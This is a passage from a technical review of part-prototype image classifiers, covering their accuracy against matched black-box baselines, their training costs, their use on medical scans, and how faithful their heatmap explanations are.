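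The accuracy loss depends on the backbone as well as the prototype method, so a reported loss means little without the backbone's name. InfoDisent, an earlier method that also leaves the backbone unchanged, lost 13 points on ResNet-50 but 1.3 on ConvNeXt-Large, where it was practically level with ProtoQuant.

On smaller datasets, ProtoQuant's accuracy stays close to that of its backbones. Janusz and colleagues tested it with ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny and a small transformer on birds, cars, dogs and flowers, for twelve comparisons. ProtoQuant was more accurate than the backbone in three, equal in two and less accurate in seven. The largest loss was 2.0 points, for ResNet-50 on birds.

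Carretero and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained nine convolutional backbones on five datasets, once with an ordinary linear last layer and once with OPAL, a prototype method. The OPAL version matched or beat the black box in 39 of the 45 settings, by 2.94 points on average, and its largest drop in accuracy was 1.0 point.

That average covers large differences between datasets. Averaged over the nine backbones, the gain is 7.6 points on cars and 4.5 on birds, but only 1.1 each on pets and dogs and 0.4 on flowers. Cars and birds account for more than four fifths of the total gain. With ResNet-50, accuracy on cars rises from 71.9% to 84.3%. A more constrained last layer would be unlikely to add twelve points to a well-trained network, so the black-box figures need a closer look.

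### One network with two baselines

Both papers tested ConvNeXt-Tiny as a black box on CUB, a public dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Carretero and colleagues report 84.2% accuracy, and Janusz and colleagues report 88.4%. OPAL's 85.6% is 1.4 points above the first figure and 2.8 points below the second. The same pattern holds on the other three datasets that the papers share.

| Dataset | Black box in Carretero and colleagues | OPAL | Black box in Janusz and colleagues | ProtoQuant |
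|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Cars | 87.8% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Dogs | 85.3% | 86.9% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Flowers | 95.6% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 97.0% |

In every row, OPAL is more accurate than its own baseline but less accurate than the other one. With ResNet-50, the baselines are even further apart, at 72.6% and 84.5% on birds and 71.9% and 89.0% on cars.

The training protocols explain some of this. Carretero and colleagues held back 20% of the training photographs to choose the best version of each model, leaving roughly 24 of about 30 pictures per bird species for training. They trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) at a constant learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights. They cropped the bird and dog photographs to the animal, but this should make the task easier, so it does not explain their lower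 baseline.

Janusz and colleagues trained ProtoQuant with a learning rate that rises briefly and then declines, and with stronger augmentation (artificial variation of the training images). They do not say explicitly whether the 88.4% baseline was trained the same way. They also kept the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy and then reported accuracy on validation data. If those are the same images, the reported accuracies are somewhat inflated, because a model tends to do better on the images used to select it than on new ones.

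Neither paper tested which of these differences matters most, but there are signs that better training would have made Carretero and colleagues' black boxes more accurate. Their larger ConvNeXt models do worse than the smallest one on birds (81.7% and 82.1%, against 84.2%) and on cars, although larger networks usually do at least as well when the training suits them. Their ConvNeXt-Tiny scores 76.7% on ImageNet, while the network's designers reported 82.1% in 2022. Carretero and colleagues started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so their further training seems to have made the network worse.

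OPAL and the black boxes were trained with the same recipe, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Under this recipe, replacing the ordinary last layer with OPAL usually improves accuracy. The comparison does not show that OPAL beats a ConvNeXt-Tiny trained as well as possible. A better recipe might improve OPAL too, so its lead might grow, shrink or disappear. The missing experiment is to tune the training separately for the black box and OPAL, with the same budget for each, and then compare them once on untouched test images.

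Le and colleagues ask for much the same in medical imaging. A new model usually differs from earlier ones in its backbone, pretraining and training data as well as its prototypes, so they hold that researchers can't credit a gain over another paper's model to the prototype design alone. They recommend comparing each model with the same backbone without the prototype layer, using identical data splits and training budget, and reporting how results vary between runs.

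Published accuracy figures for part-prototype models also vary between research groups. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* reports new training runs of three designs, using a ResNet-50 backbone and a test set separate from the images used to choose settings. On birds, ProtoPNet reached 70.2%, ProtoPool 67.3% and PIP-Net 74.0%, compared with 79.2%, 85.5% and 82.0% in the two 2026 papers. The researchers expected lower accuracy because their training departed from the original procedures, so the separate test set is not the only cause. They trained no black box, so their results do not directly measure the gap. But when a design's accuracy varies by 8 to 18 points between papers, the published figures cannot support a claim that it differs from a black box by one or two points.

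### The price of a short explanation

Accuracy figures usually describe a model that uses all its prototypes, while the explanation shows only a few. Janusz and colleagues measured how much this matters with a version of ProtoQuant that has 3,000 prototypes for the 200 bird species. For each species, they set all but the largest prototype weights to zero. They then repeated the test after fine-tuning, which trains the model further so that it can adapt to having fewer prototypes.

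| Prototypes kept per species | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.76% | not tested |
| 50 | 85.12% | not tested |
| 20 | 77.48% | not tested |
| 10 | 67.21% | 86.07% |
| 5 | 56.14% | 78.24% |
| 1 | 31.26% | 42.03% |

Cutting the list to ten prototypes lowers accuracy by 20.55 percentage points, so the answer for at least one photograph in five changes from right to wrong. If a program displayed only those ten while using all 3,000, its explanation would omit evidence that decides many of its predictions. Quoting the full model's accuracy beside such a short explanation would be misleading.

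Fine-tuning recovers most of the loss. The model with ten prototypes per species scores 86.07%, which is 1.7 points below the full version. Someone who wants explanations with ten items therefore gives up about 2.3 points of accuracy compared with the 88.4% black box, while the headline comparison suggests a loss of less than one point. With five items, the loss is about ten points.

The total number of prototypes matters much less. In a separate test with ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant scored 86.04% with 500 prototypes shared among all 200 species and 87.67% with 4,000. The information that distinguishes species seems to be spread over many prototypes, and a model needs training to concentrate it in a few. OPAL has only five prototypes per class from the start and still beats its own baseline, so a limit of five need not reduce accuracy as much as it does for ProtoQuant. It is unknown whether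 that holds against the stronger baseline.

### Medical images

Part-prototype models are unusually well suited to classifying birds and cars, because the classes differ in nameable parts such as a crest or a headlamp. But disease can be diffuse, and one medical image can contain many findings. Medical results matter more for judging whether these models can replace black boxes, but few medical studies compare a part-prototype model with a matched black box and report enough to judge the difference in accuracy.

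IAIA-BL, the mammography system that scores the margins of breast masses, has one of the clearest comparisons. Its usual measure is AUROC, which is the same measure as the c-statistic for CHA₂DS₂-VASc. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a shorter paper on the system, gives these results for predicting malignancy:

| Source of the prediction | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
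|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.94 |
| VGG-16 black box | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| Radiologists' estimates | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.97 |

The black box is ahead by 0.03, but the intervals overlap so much that IAIA-BL could be clearly worse or slightly better. For margin type, Barnett and colleagues report that IAIA-BL was "comparable" to VGG-16 by AUROC and classified 83% of 78 test cases correctly, with an interval from 75% to 92%. One case more or less changes that accuracy by 1.3 points, and narrowing the interval to ±1.5 points would take about 2,400 cases. "Comparable" here means that the test could not detect a difference, and with so few cases it would have missed all but a large one.

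The two models also used different information. IAIA-BL had to base its malignancy score on the lesion's margin alone, and radiologists' markings in its training data helped direct it to the relevant tissue. VGG-16 could use anything in the image, and it did use regions entirely outside the lesion. Those regions may contain legitimate evidence, such as the density of the surrounding breast, but they may also contain shortcuts that work only on images from the same hospital. If VGG-16 relied on such shortcuts, its 0.03 advantage would overstate how much better it is for new patients at other hospitals.

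External validation, or testing on data from a source not used in training, could distinguish between the two possibilities. Le and colleagues found that only four of the 26 medical studies with part- or case-based explanations reported such a test. The usual comparison uses images from the same source as the training data, so any shortcut a black box has learned that works on those images raises its measured accuracy.

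Comparisons on chest X-rays use much larger datasets but match the models less carefully. One public collection from the US National Institutes of Health holds 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. *Explainable Transformer Prototypes for Medical Diagnoses* (2024) lists an average AUROC of 0.822 over 14 disease labels in this collection for XProtoNet, which adapts ProtoPNet by letting each prototype cover an area of variable size. *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks in Medical Diagnosis* (2021) gives 0.843 on the same collection for CheXNet, a well-known black-box model. Both models use a version of the DenseNet backbone.

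The difference of 0.021 may not be due to the prototypes, because the two figures come from separate papers. Differences in how each team divided the patients, prepared the images or trained the network could produce a gap of this size in either direction. The comparison suggests only that XProtoNet performs in the same range as a good black box.

*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that ProtoPNet averaged an AUROC of 0.502 on 668 chest X-rays with 14 labels, where guessing would give 0.5. For 13 of the labels the best threshold was zero, so the model marked nearly every patient as having the condition. XProtoNet, a close relative, did far better on a similar task, so the failure probably comes more from how ProtoPNet carried over to this task than from prototypes in general. Still, it shows that a design with respectable results on bird images can fail completely on a new kind of image.

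Other work reports success. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes a ProtoPNet that improved the classification of breast masses on mammograms. Le and colleagues also mention studies in which prototype models matched black boxes, though with more complicated designs and training. One of the two they cite, by Wang and colleagues, trains a prototype model for mammograms with help from a black box and then combines the predictions of both, so the accuracy and the reasoning behind the combined prediction come partly from the black box.

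### Whether a trade-off is necessary

Supporters of part-prototype models often present the accuracy question as settled. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), which introduces a successor to IAIA-BL, describes recent case-based models as "performing on par with other state-of-the-art models". *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), by Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin and Chen, says that ProtoPNets offer "the predictive power of neural networks" together with interpretable reasoning. It cites the original ProtoPNet paper for this claim, but that paper reported a loss of accuracy. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, however, calls the challenge of matching black-box accuracy with truly interpretable models unresolved.

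There is decent evidence that a prototype layer need not be much less accurate than an ordinary last layer on the same backbone. ProtoQuant comes within a point or so of two strong networks on ImageNet and matches its small transformer exactly on birds and dogs. OPAL's results show that constraints on the last layer can even improve accuracy, perhaps because they keep a network from fitting accidental details when there are few training pictures per class. These results fit Rudin's argument that many different models can be nearly equally accurate on the same data. But ProtoQuant loses three points with ResNet-50, so near-parity is not guaranteed, and almost all the good evidence comes from photographs of animals, plants, cars and everyday objects.

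Researchers compare a part-prototype model with a black box that uses the same backbone, to isolate the effect of the prototypes. A hospital has no reason to hold the backbone fixed and will compare the model with the most accurate program it can buy. A part-prototype model could therefore match its own backbone exactly and still be less accurate than the hospital's best alternative. On ImageNet, ProtoQuant with ViT-B/16 is only 0.57 points behind its own backbone but 4.0 points behind the ConvNeXt-Large black box in the same table. On birds, OPAL raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 8.2 points to 80.8%, but the better-trained ConvNeXt-Tiny reaches 88.4% without prototypes.

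The best black-box competitor in medicine may also have advantages unrelated to its last layer, such as a larger private collection of scans or years of refinement. Adding prototypes to that product might reduce its accuracy only slightly, but only its maker can do it, because the weights are secret. An outside team has to start from a public backbone and whatever scans it can obtain. VGG-16, the black box that IAIA-BL roughly matched, dates from 2014, and nobody has published a direct comparison of IAIA-BL with a commercial program such as Transpara.

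Rudin's proposed mandate would bar a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so the choice of baseline would also decide which black boxes are barred. If the mandate covered bird identification, OPAL would rule out the ConvNeXt-Tiny that Carretero and colleagues trained but not the one in Janusz and colleagues' table, although both use the same network and dataset. A workable rule would have to specify the competing product, the patients on whom both models are tested and the largest difference that still counts as equal.

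## The cost of training a part-prototype model and fitting it to clinical data

Part-prototype models are harder to train than ordinary networks, and published accuracy depends on how well a team trained its model. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) ask why practitioners still choose black boxes when some prototype models have matched them. They think an important reason is that researchers do not know which design choices and settings make prototype models perform well, so the models are hard to apply to new data.

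Developers usually train an ordinary image classifier by taking a backbone pretrained on photographs, adding a last layer and adjusting all the weights together to reduce one measure of error, the loss. Training ProtoPNet takes three stages, and its loss has three parts.

### ProtoPNet's three training stages

In the first stage, training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes while the last layer stays fixed at its starting weights of 1 and −0.5. Chen and colleagues minimise this sum:

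loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

- Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. It is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability.
- The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. Reducing it pulls patches and prototypes of the same class together.
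- The separation cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch and any prototype of another class, averaged in the same way and given a minus sign. Reducing it pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes.

The developers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. In the worked example of the spiculated breast mass, the closest spiculated prototype is at a distance of 0.2, so the cluster cost is 0.04. The closest circumscribed prototype is at a distance of 1.0, so the separation cost is −1.0. The model already gives the right answer a probability of 99.7%, so the cross-entropy is about 0.003. Training would still move the prototypes, because it can reduce the other two terms further.

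After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that matches no real image exactly. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest feature vector from a real image of its class. With about 30 photographs per bird species and 49 cells in each, a prototype has roughly 1,470 candidates.

Projection can change predictions because it moves the prototypes. If it moved Spiculated A by 0.3, the distance to the matching patch could grow from 0.2 to 0.5, and the similarity would fall from 3.26 to 1.61. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Provided that the prototypes move only slightly, the score of the correct class falls by at most

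Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much movement is allowed. The other classes' scores rise by at most the same amount, so the prediction cannot change if the correct class was ahead by 2Δ.

The guarantee covers fewer cases than it seems to. With ten prototypes per class, 2Δ is at least 13.9 points, whereas the two sparrow-head prototypes described earlier differed by 2.5 points on a clear photograph. The permitted movement also shrinks as the match gets closer. For a patch at a distance of 0.2, it is less than 0.083, so the theorem would not cover the move of 0.3. The proof also assumes that prototypes have no effect on other classes' scores, but the last-layer weights linking them to those classes are still −0.5 at the first projection.

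The third stage adjusts only the last layer, using the penalty on other-class weights described earlier. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Developers often repeat the three stages, which creates what Carretero and colleagues call the "moving target" problem. When backbone training resumes, the feature vector of every patch changes, including the patch a prototype was copied from. The prototype then no longer matches the picture that represents it, so the model needs another projection. Willard and colleagues alternate between training and projection ten times. They note that early projections can temporarily lower accuracy, so the usual rule of stopping when accuracy no longer improves would end training too soon. Instead, they measure accuracy before and after each projection and stop after three projections in a row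 without improvement.

### Duplicates, settings and chance

Nothing in ProtoPNet's loss requires the ten prototypes of a class to differ. The cluster cost requires only one prototype of the right class to be close to a patch, so all ten can raise the score by matching the same conspicuous crest. Duplicates also arise across classes. Elhadri and colleagues point out that when a part distinguishes a group of classes, ProtoPNet has to learn a separate prototype of it for each class in the group.

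*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* reports how many prototypes respond to a single image, counting those whose similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity. Its table gives the average and standard deviation over four training runs.

| Task | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 1,348 ± 147 | 168 ± 15 | 68 ± 0.3 |
| 196 car models | 1,198 ± 106 | 170 ± 51 | 69 ± 0.3 |
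| 10 kinds of animal | 16 ± 4 | 3 ± 1 | 71 ± 0.7 |
| 49 visible attributes of animals | 184 ± 18 | 88 ± 21 | 70 ± 0.3 |

One ProtoPNet produced 1,348 responses to a bird picture, but most hardly affected the score of any one species because 99.3% of the last-layer weights were practically zero. That left about 14 weights per species. A user could read 14 comparisons, but would need to read about 14 more to see why a second species scored lower.

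The number of responding prototypes varied by about 11% between runs for ProtoPNet on birds and by 30% for ProtoPool on cars, while accuracy varied by about a percentage point or less. Each run used a different part of the training data, so the variation reflects both the data and chance. Chance alone can change the prototypes, because the loss does not specify which one should represent the crest and which the wing. Two runs that differ only in their random choices can therefore reach the same accuracy with different prototypes. Willard and colleagues found many equally accurate models whose prototypes differed greatly in measured quality. Black boxes also change from run to run, but a hospital that retrained a part-prototype model might have to explain to its doctors why the model's reasons had changed when its diagnoses had not.

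Tuning the model's settings requires additional training runs. Willard and colleagues tuned nine settings for the basic model, including the number of prototypes per class, the learning rate, the weights of the loss terms and the number of training rounds before the first projection. Testing every combination of only three values per setting would take 19,683 training runs. Prototypes that can bend to fit the image add four more settings.

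*Human-aligned Deep Learning* trained ProtoPNet on breast masses, with 844 original images in each training set, expanded to 27,852 by data augmentation. It tested random combinations of nine settings, training each combination five times on different splits of the data. The best combination was the 29th in the list, so the search took at least 145 training runs. The first three combinations had average accuracies of 71.8%, 75.3% and 74.6%, with standard deviations of 3.8 to 6.9 percentage points between splits. With so much variation, a search on a dataset this small can easily pick a combination that did well by chance.

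Willard and colleagues' framework, ProtoPNeXt, automates the search for settings with Bayesian optimisation, in which a quick-to-run statistical model predicts from the finished runs which settings are worth trying next. Each search had a limit of 12 days of GPU time, which took three calendar days with four models training in parallel. The largest improvement came from changing the model itself, by replacing ProtoPNet's distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. On all six backbones, the first cosine model they tried was more accurate than the best model the search found with the original distance.

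With cosine similarity, the searches stopped finding better models after less than 100 GPU-hours, or about four days on one GPU. Many research groups can afford that, so computing costs alone probably have not kept these models out of hospitals. A second set of searches optimised for prototype quality as well as accuracy. One resulting model had only 253 prototypes for the 200 bird species and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. However, these results come from bird photographs, with a supporting test on dogs, and a new dataset would need its own search. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, later work from the same university, also used Bayesian optimisation to train its reference models.

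### Merging, sharing and branching

Other remedies change how the model learns or arranges its prototypes. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) starts with a fully trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes that represent the same feature. It finds them by comparing the scores that two prototypes give to every training image. The distance between their vectors is a poor guide, because the separation cost pushes prototypes of different classes apart even when they represent the same feature. If the scores are nearly the same, one prototype replaces the other and takes over its last-layer weights. A short round of training then adjusts the last layer, and the process repeats.

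In one case, this procedure merged 18 prototypes from 17 bird species into one for a belly brighter than the wings. With a ResNet-34 backbone, it reduced 2,000 prototypes to 400. The merged model was 6.4 points more accurate than one that shared 400 prototypes from the start, so getting the better small model still required training the large one first.

ProtoPool, from the same group, avoids the separate merging stage. As *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) describes, all classes share one pool of prototypes, and each class fills a fixed number of slots from it. Each slot starts with a probability for every prototype. Training adds random noise to these probabilities and gradually reduces the noise until each slot holds one prototype. An extra loss term discourages a class from filling two slots with the same prototype. The pool is small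 (205 prototypes for the birds in the comparison above), but developers have to set another loss weight and a schedule for the noise.

ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity. In the worked example, Spiculated A has a maximum of 3.26 and an average of 1.02, so its score becomes 2.23. A background prototype that matched all four cells equally well would score zero. This helps with photographs, where a match everywhere usually means sky or grass. In medicine, a prototype of a disease that affects a whole lung could also match everywhere, and the subtraction would then remove evidence of the disease.

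ProtoTree replaces the last layer with a decision tree. According to the review *Part-Prototypes Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), each branching point holds one prototype, and the model finds the image patch closest to it. The image goes right with probability e^(−d), where d is the distance between patch and prototype, and left otherwise. At a distance of 0.2, that is 82% right and 18% left. Each endpoint of the tree has its own class probabilities, and the prediction is their average, weighted by the probability of reaching each endpoint. A tree with nine levels of branching needs 511 prototypes, but a single path through it involves only nine comparisons. ProtoTree's loss is simpler because it doesn't need the cluster and separation terms, but the model is still not dependable, as its poor results on flowers and dogs show.

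### Pretrained and fixed prototypes

All these methods need labelled examples to discover prototypes, and medical labels are expensive because specialists have to provide them. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learns the prototypes from unlabelled data first. It works mainly with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

1. The model compares each recording with a bank of prototypes. Training makes the resulting similarities agree for two recordings of the same patient and differ for different patients. An added loss term keeps the prototypes apart.
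2. For a new diagnostic task, an algorithm assigns a set number of prototypes to each label. It solves a standard matching problem and needs no further training.
3. Developers can then fine-tune the model on labelled recordings.
4. Projection replaces each prototype with a real example that has the right label, and training fits the last layer.

With as few as 256 labelled recordings, ProtoSSL did better than prototype models trained only with labels. With the full datasets, it did better only after fine-tuning. Several tasks can share one bank of prototypes, so a hospital that adds a diagnosis does not have to learn its prototypes from scratch. The method still requires a large unlabelled collection, and Song and colleagues tested it on ECGs and sound recordings, not on medical images.

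OPAL's fixed prototypes remove the moving target. Each class has five axes of its own in a space where all the axes are at right angles. For 200 bird species, that makes 1,000 axes. The backbone has to learn to send each kind of part to a suitable axis, as follows:

1. A small layer turns the backbone's features into 1,000 values for each cell of the grid.
2. A softmax makes the 1,000 values in a cell compete, so that they add up to 1.
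3. The model keeps the highest value on each axis and rescales the resulting list of 1,000 numbers to length 1.
4. Every class has a target that points equally along its five axes, and the model chooses the class with the nearest target.

The model is trained in a single stage, using only cross-entropy. The targets favour models that use all five prototypes, because evidence spread evenly over the five axes counts √5 (about 2.2) times as much as the same amount on one axis. The competition within cells also limits duplication. Carretero and colleagues score duplication from 0%, when the five prototypes of a class peak in five different cells, to 100%, when they all peak in the same cell. On five datasets, average duplication ranged from 72% to 94% without the competition and was at most 4.9% with it.

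OPAL has no projection step, so its prototypes are directions chosen in advance rather than copies of training patches. It can show where an image activated an axis and give examples from other images, but no single training case defines the comparison. The five axes of a class are interchangeable at the start of training, so a different random seed could assign the head to the axis that previously represented the wing. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and used no medical images.

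### From photographs to scans and slides

The usual backbones reduce an image 32-fold in each direction, so a side of 224 pixels becomes 7 cells. The number of comparisons is the total number of cells times the number of prototypes. The table applies this calculation to a model with two classes and ten prototypes per class, using typical full-resolution image sizes.

| Input | Size in pixels | Cells | Comparisons |
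|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 49 | 980 |
| Mammogram | 2,560 × 3,328 | 8,320 | 166,400 |
| CT scan of 320 slices, read one by one | 512 × 512 × 320 | 81,920 | 1.6 million |
| Digitised tissue slide | 100,000 × 100,000 | 9.8 million | 195 million |

Doubling the resolution in every direction multiplies the number of comparisons by four for a flat image and by eight for a 3D scan, but the comparisons are a small part of the total computation. By Carretero and colleagues' figures, a ResNet-50 backbone needs 4.13 billion operations for a photograph, or about 84 million per cell. Comparing a cell's feature vector of 128 numbers with 20 prototypes takes several thousand. The computation and memory needed for a large image therefore go mainly to running the backbone and storing its intermediate results during training, and a black box needs the same amount for these steps.

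Developers of both kinds of model often shrink large images or cut them into tiles. Shrinking the mammogram in the table to 224 by 224 pixels would lose important detail. If its pixels are 0.07 mm wide, a half-millimetre calcium deposit would go from about seven pixels across to about half a pixel. Each cell would cover roughly 26 by 33 mm of the breast, which is larger than many tumours, so a radiologist would learn little from a matching patch about which detail matched. Willard and colleagues describe a similar problem with uncropped photographs, in which one prototype can cover much of a small bird.

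Full resolution also makes false matches more likely, because ProtoPNet keeps the best match in the image and more cells mean more chances of a false one. Suppose an irrelevant cell has a 1 in 10,000 chance of resembling a cancer prototype, and the cells are independent. The chance of at least one false match is 0.5% with 49 cells but 56% with 8,320. Neighbouring cells are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but prototypes for large images have to be much more specific. A black box that averages over the whole image is less affected by a single false match, though it may dilute the signal from a small tumour.

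3D scans are also difficult because backbones pretrained on photographs take 2D images as input. A model that processes a CT scan slice by slice can misclassify a blood vessel seen end-on as a nodule, because telling them apart requires the neighbouring slices. A 3D model could use those slices, but its prototypes would be small blocks of tissue that the radiologist would have to scroll through.

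### Several findings, or none

A chest X-ray can show pneumonia, fluid and an enlarged heart at once, whereas a photograph in the bird dataset has only one correct label. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* adapts ProtoPNet to images with several labels by averaging the cluster and separation costs over all the correct ones. As written, however, the separation cost for one label pushes the image away from the prototypes of every other label, including other correct labels. If an X-ray shows both pneumonia and fluid, the pneumonia term would push it away from the fluid prototypes.

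Its test on 49 visible attributes of animals shows how hard the resulting explanations can be to read. Only 18% of ProtoPNet's last-layer weights were close to zero, so the score for a single attribute drew on about 400 of the 490 prototypes, and nearly half of the weights were negative. In PIP-Net, 98.7% of the weights were close to zero and none were negative. The problem therefore comes more from ProtoPNet's design and training than from having several labels.

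XProtoNet, the chest X-ray model, avoids the conflict by treating each disease as a separate yes-or-no question. It pulls an image towards a disease's prototypes when the disease is present and pushes it away only when the disease is absent. It also predicts a map of where each prototype is likely to occur and combines the features in that area, so a prototype can represent a large finding. Learning the map requires two further loss terms, one to keep the area small and one to make the map shift or rotate with the image.

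Combining different kinds of data can make the prototypes impossible to display. Elhadri and colleagues describe MMPNet, whose prototypes represent patterns over time across several types of input and cannot be turned back into something a person could look at. A black box can combine the same inputs without this loss because it isn't designed to show examples.

Healthy scans are also difficult because "normal" describes the whole image, whereas a tumour has a location. ProtoPNet has to learn prototypes for the normal class, and these will resemble healthy tissue. Most scans with a tumour also contain plenty of healthy tissue, so they closely match the normal prototypes too. The separation loss then pushes that tissue away from the normal prototypes, although it may look the same as tissue in a healthy patient.

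A part-prototype model can find evidence that disease is absent by looking for healthy tissue where disease would be expected. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net for ankle fractures whose "no fracture" prototype covers a region where fractures often occur. A match is reasonable evidence against a fracture at that spot, but it doesn't rule out one elsewhere. XProtoNet needs no normal prototypes because it treats a scan as normal if every disease scores low, so its explanation for a healthy patient is a list of poor matches. Black boxes also have to recognise the absence of disease, but they can use the whole image without identifying a part that shows it.

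### New hospitals and unfamiliar inputs

A model trained at one hospital will be used with different scanners and patients at another. Le and colleagues write that ordinary deep-learning models often lose a lot of accuracy on outside data, so this problem is not specific to part-prototype models.

Prototypes could be vulnerable at a new site because projection ties them to patches from the original hospital. If a new scanner shifted the feature vectors by 0.3, the closest matches could lose half their score, as in the projection example. As a possible repair, Le and colleagues note that developers can re-estimate the prototypes from a few scans at the new site, which takes less data than retraining the whole model. Local radiologists would then also see examples from their own scanner.

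*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* includes a rough substitute for an external test, in which the test photographs show animals against different backgrounds from those in training. ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net all reached 90% to 91% accuracy. The paper gives no black-box result for comparison and no result on familiar backgrounds, so the figures do not show how much the new backgrounds reduced accuracy.

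Some inputs belong to none of the classes, such as a scan of the wrong body part or a disease absent from the training data. A standard classifier has to choose one of its classes anyway. ProtoPNet has an advantage here in principle, because an image unlike anything in training should be far from every prototype. If all four prototypes in the worked example were at a distance of 2.0 from the image, both classes would score 0.45 and each would get a probability of 50%. Developers could also set the program to give no answer when the highest similarity falls below a threshold. This works only if the backbone places unfamiliar images far from the prototypes, and nothing in ProtoPNet's loss trains it to do so.

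PIP-Net can already return no prediction when it finds no confident match, but OPAL rescales its vector of match scores to length 1, which can make weak matches look strong. Few medical researchers have studied the problem. Of the 486 studies in Le and colleagues' survey, three deal mainly with recognising classes missing from the training data, and nine with detecting anomalies.

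## Whether the explanation shows what the model used

The difficulties of training part-prototype models would matter less if their explanations were reliably faithful, meaning that they showed what the model used. The explanations are only partly faithful. ProtoPNet shows users the exact amounts it adds up to make a prediction, but it only estimates which place in the image each amount came from, and several tests have found those estimates unreliable.

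### The exact part and the estimated part

In the worked example of the breast mass, the model reached a spiculated score of 4.87 by adding 3.26 for one prototype and 1.61 for another. These numbers are part of the model's computation, so nobody has to estimate each prototype's contribution. Chen and colleagues contrasted this with methods that find prototypes for a network after training. The network doesn't use those prototypes in its computation, so explanations based on them do not always match its decisions. Saliency maps have a similar weakness because a separate method divides the credit for a prediction among the pixels afterwards, and different methods can divide it differently.

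Besides the sum, the display indicates that the mass's upper right edge resembles the spikes in training image A. The model itself only compared two lists of numbers. A separate step after the prediction supplied both the location in the new image and the cropped picture of the prototype, so a doctor can check the addition but has to trust the pictures. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) accordingly treat the reasoning of these models as correct by design, except for the step that turns feature vectors into image patches.

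### How the heatmap is made

ProtoPNet compares a prototype with each cell of a 7-by-7 grid, which gives 49 similarities to display on a photograph of 50,176 pixels. The program stretches the grid to the size of the photograph with bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface to the known values. It then takes the highest 5% of the values, about 2,500 pixels, and shows the user the smallest rectangle that contains them as the matching patch.

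Carmichael and colleagues argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this procedure misleads people. The smooth heatmap looks as if the model had rated every pixel, but the model computes only one similarity for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. The rectangle can also end up in the wrong place. If two cells in opposite corners matched almost equally well, the rectangle around both could cover most of the photograph.

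The most serious fault is that a cell's feature vector can depend on pixels far outside its own block. Most convolutional layers mix each value with its neighbours, so over many layers the area a cell can depend on, called its receptive field, becomes large. Carmichael and colleagues put the average receptive field at 100% of the image for most of the backbones in earlier part-prototype papers. The lowest figure, for VGG-19, was about 70%. A rectangle around a small part of the image therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have affected the score. On a mammogram, part of the similarity score for a cell over the edge of a mass could come from a label in the corner, and the heatmap would still highlight the edge.

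It is even an assumption that a cell's position in the grid matches a location in the photograph. If a backbone swapped the rows and columns of its grid in the last step, ProtoPNet's predictions would stay the same, because it keeps the highest similarity wherever that occurs, but a match in the upper right corner would appear in the lower left. Standard backbones do not do this, but ProtoPNet's loss does not require the grid to line up with the photograph.

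Post-hoc heatmaps share some of these faults. Grad-CAM, a common method for ordinary networks, weights the features in a late grid by their influence on the chosen class and then enlarges the coarse map. The cells in that grid have large receptive fields, as they do in ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's heatmap has the advantage of belonging to one prototype with a known score, but it is no better at locating the pixels that produced the score.

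### Measuring the error and correcting it

A cell does not necessarily depend on every pixel in a large receptive field, and pixels near the centre usually count for more. Carmichael and colleagues therefore measured how well heatmaps identify the important pixels. They started with an image of random pixels and restored the real ones in order of their heatmap values, highest first. The better the heatmap, the sooner the image's similarity to the prototype returns to its original level.

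They compared the usual enlarged heatmap with a corrected one, which assigns each cell's similarity to all the pixels in that cell's receptive field. They also cut the backbones off at earlier layers, where receptive fields are smaller. The table shows the results on bird photographs for three networks, each cut off at two depths.

| Backbone and depth | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels restored, enlarged heatmap | Pixels restored, corrected heatmap |
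|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, earlier | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG-13, later | 33.5% | 78.1% | 99.2% | 29.5% |
| VGG-16, earlier | 15.7% | 76.4% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| VGG-16, later | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG-19, earlier | 22.8% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 21.4% |
| VGG-19, later | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |

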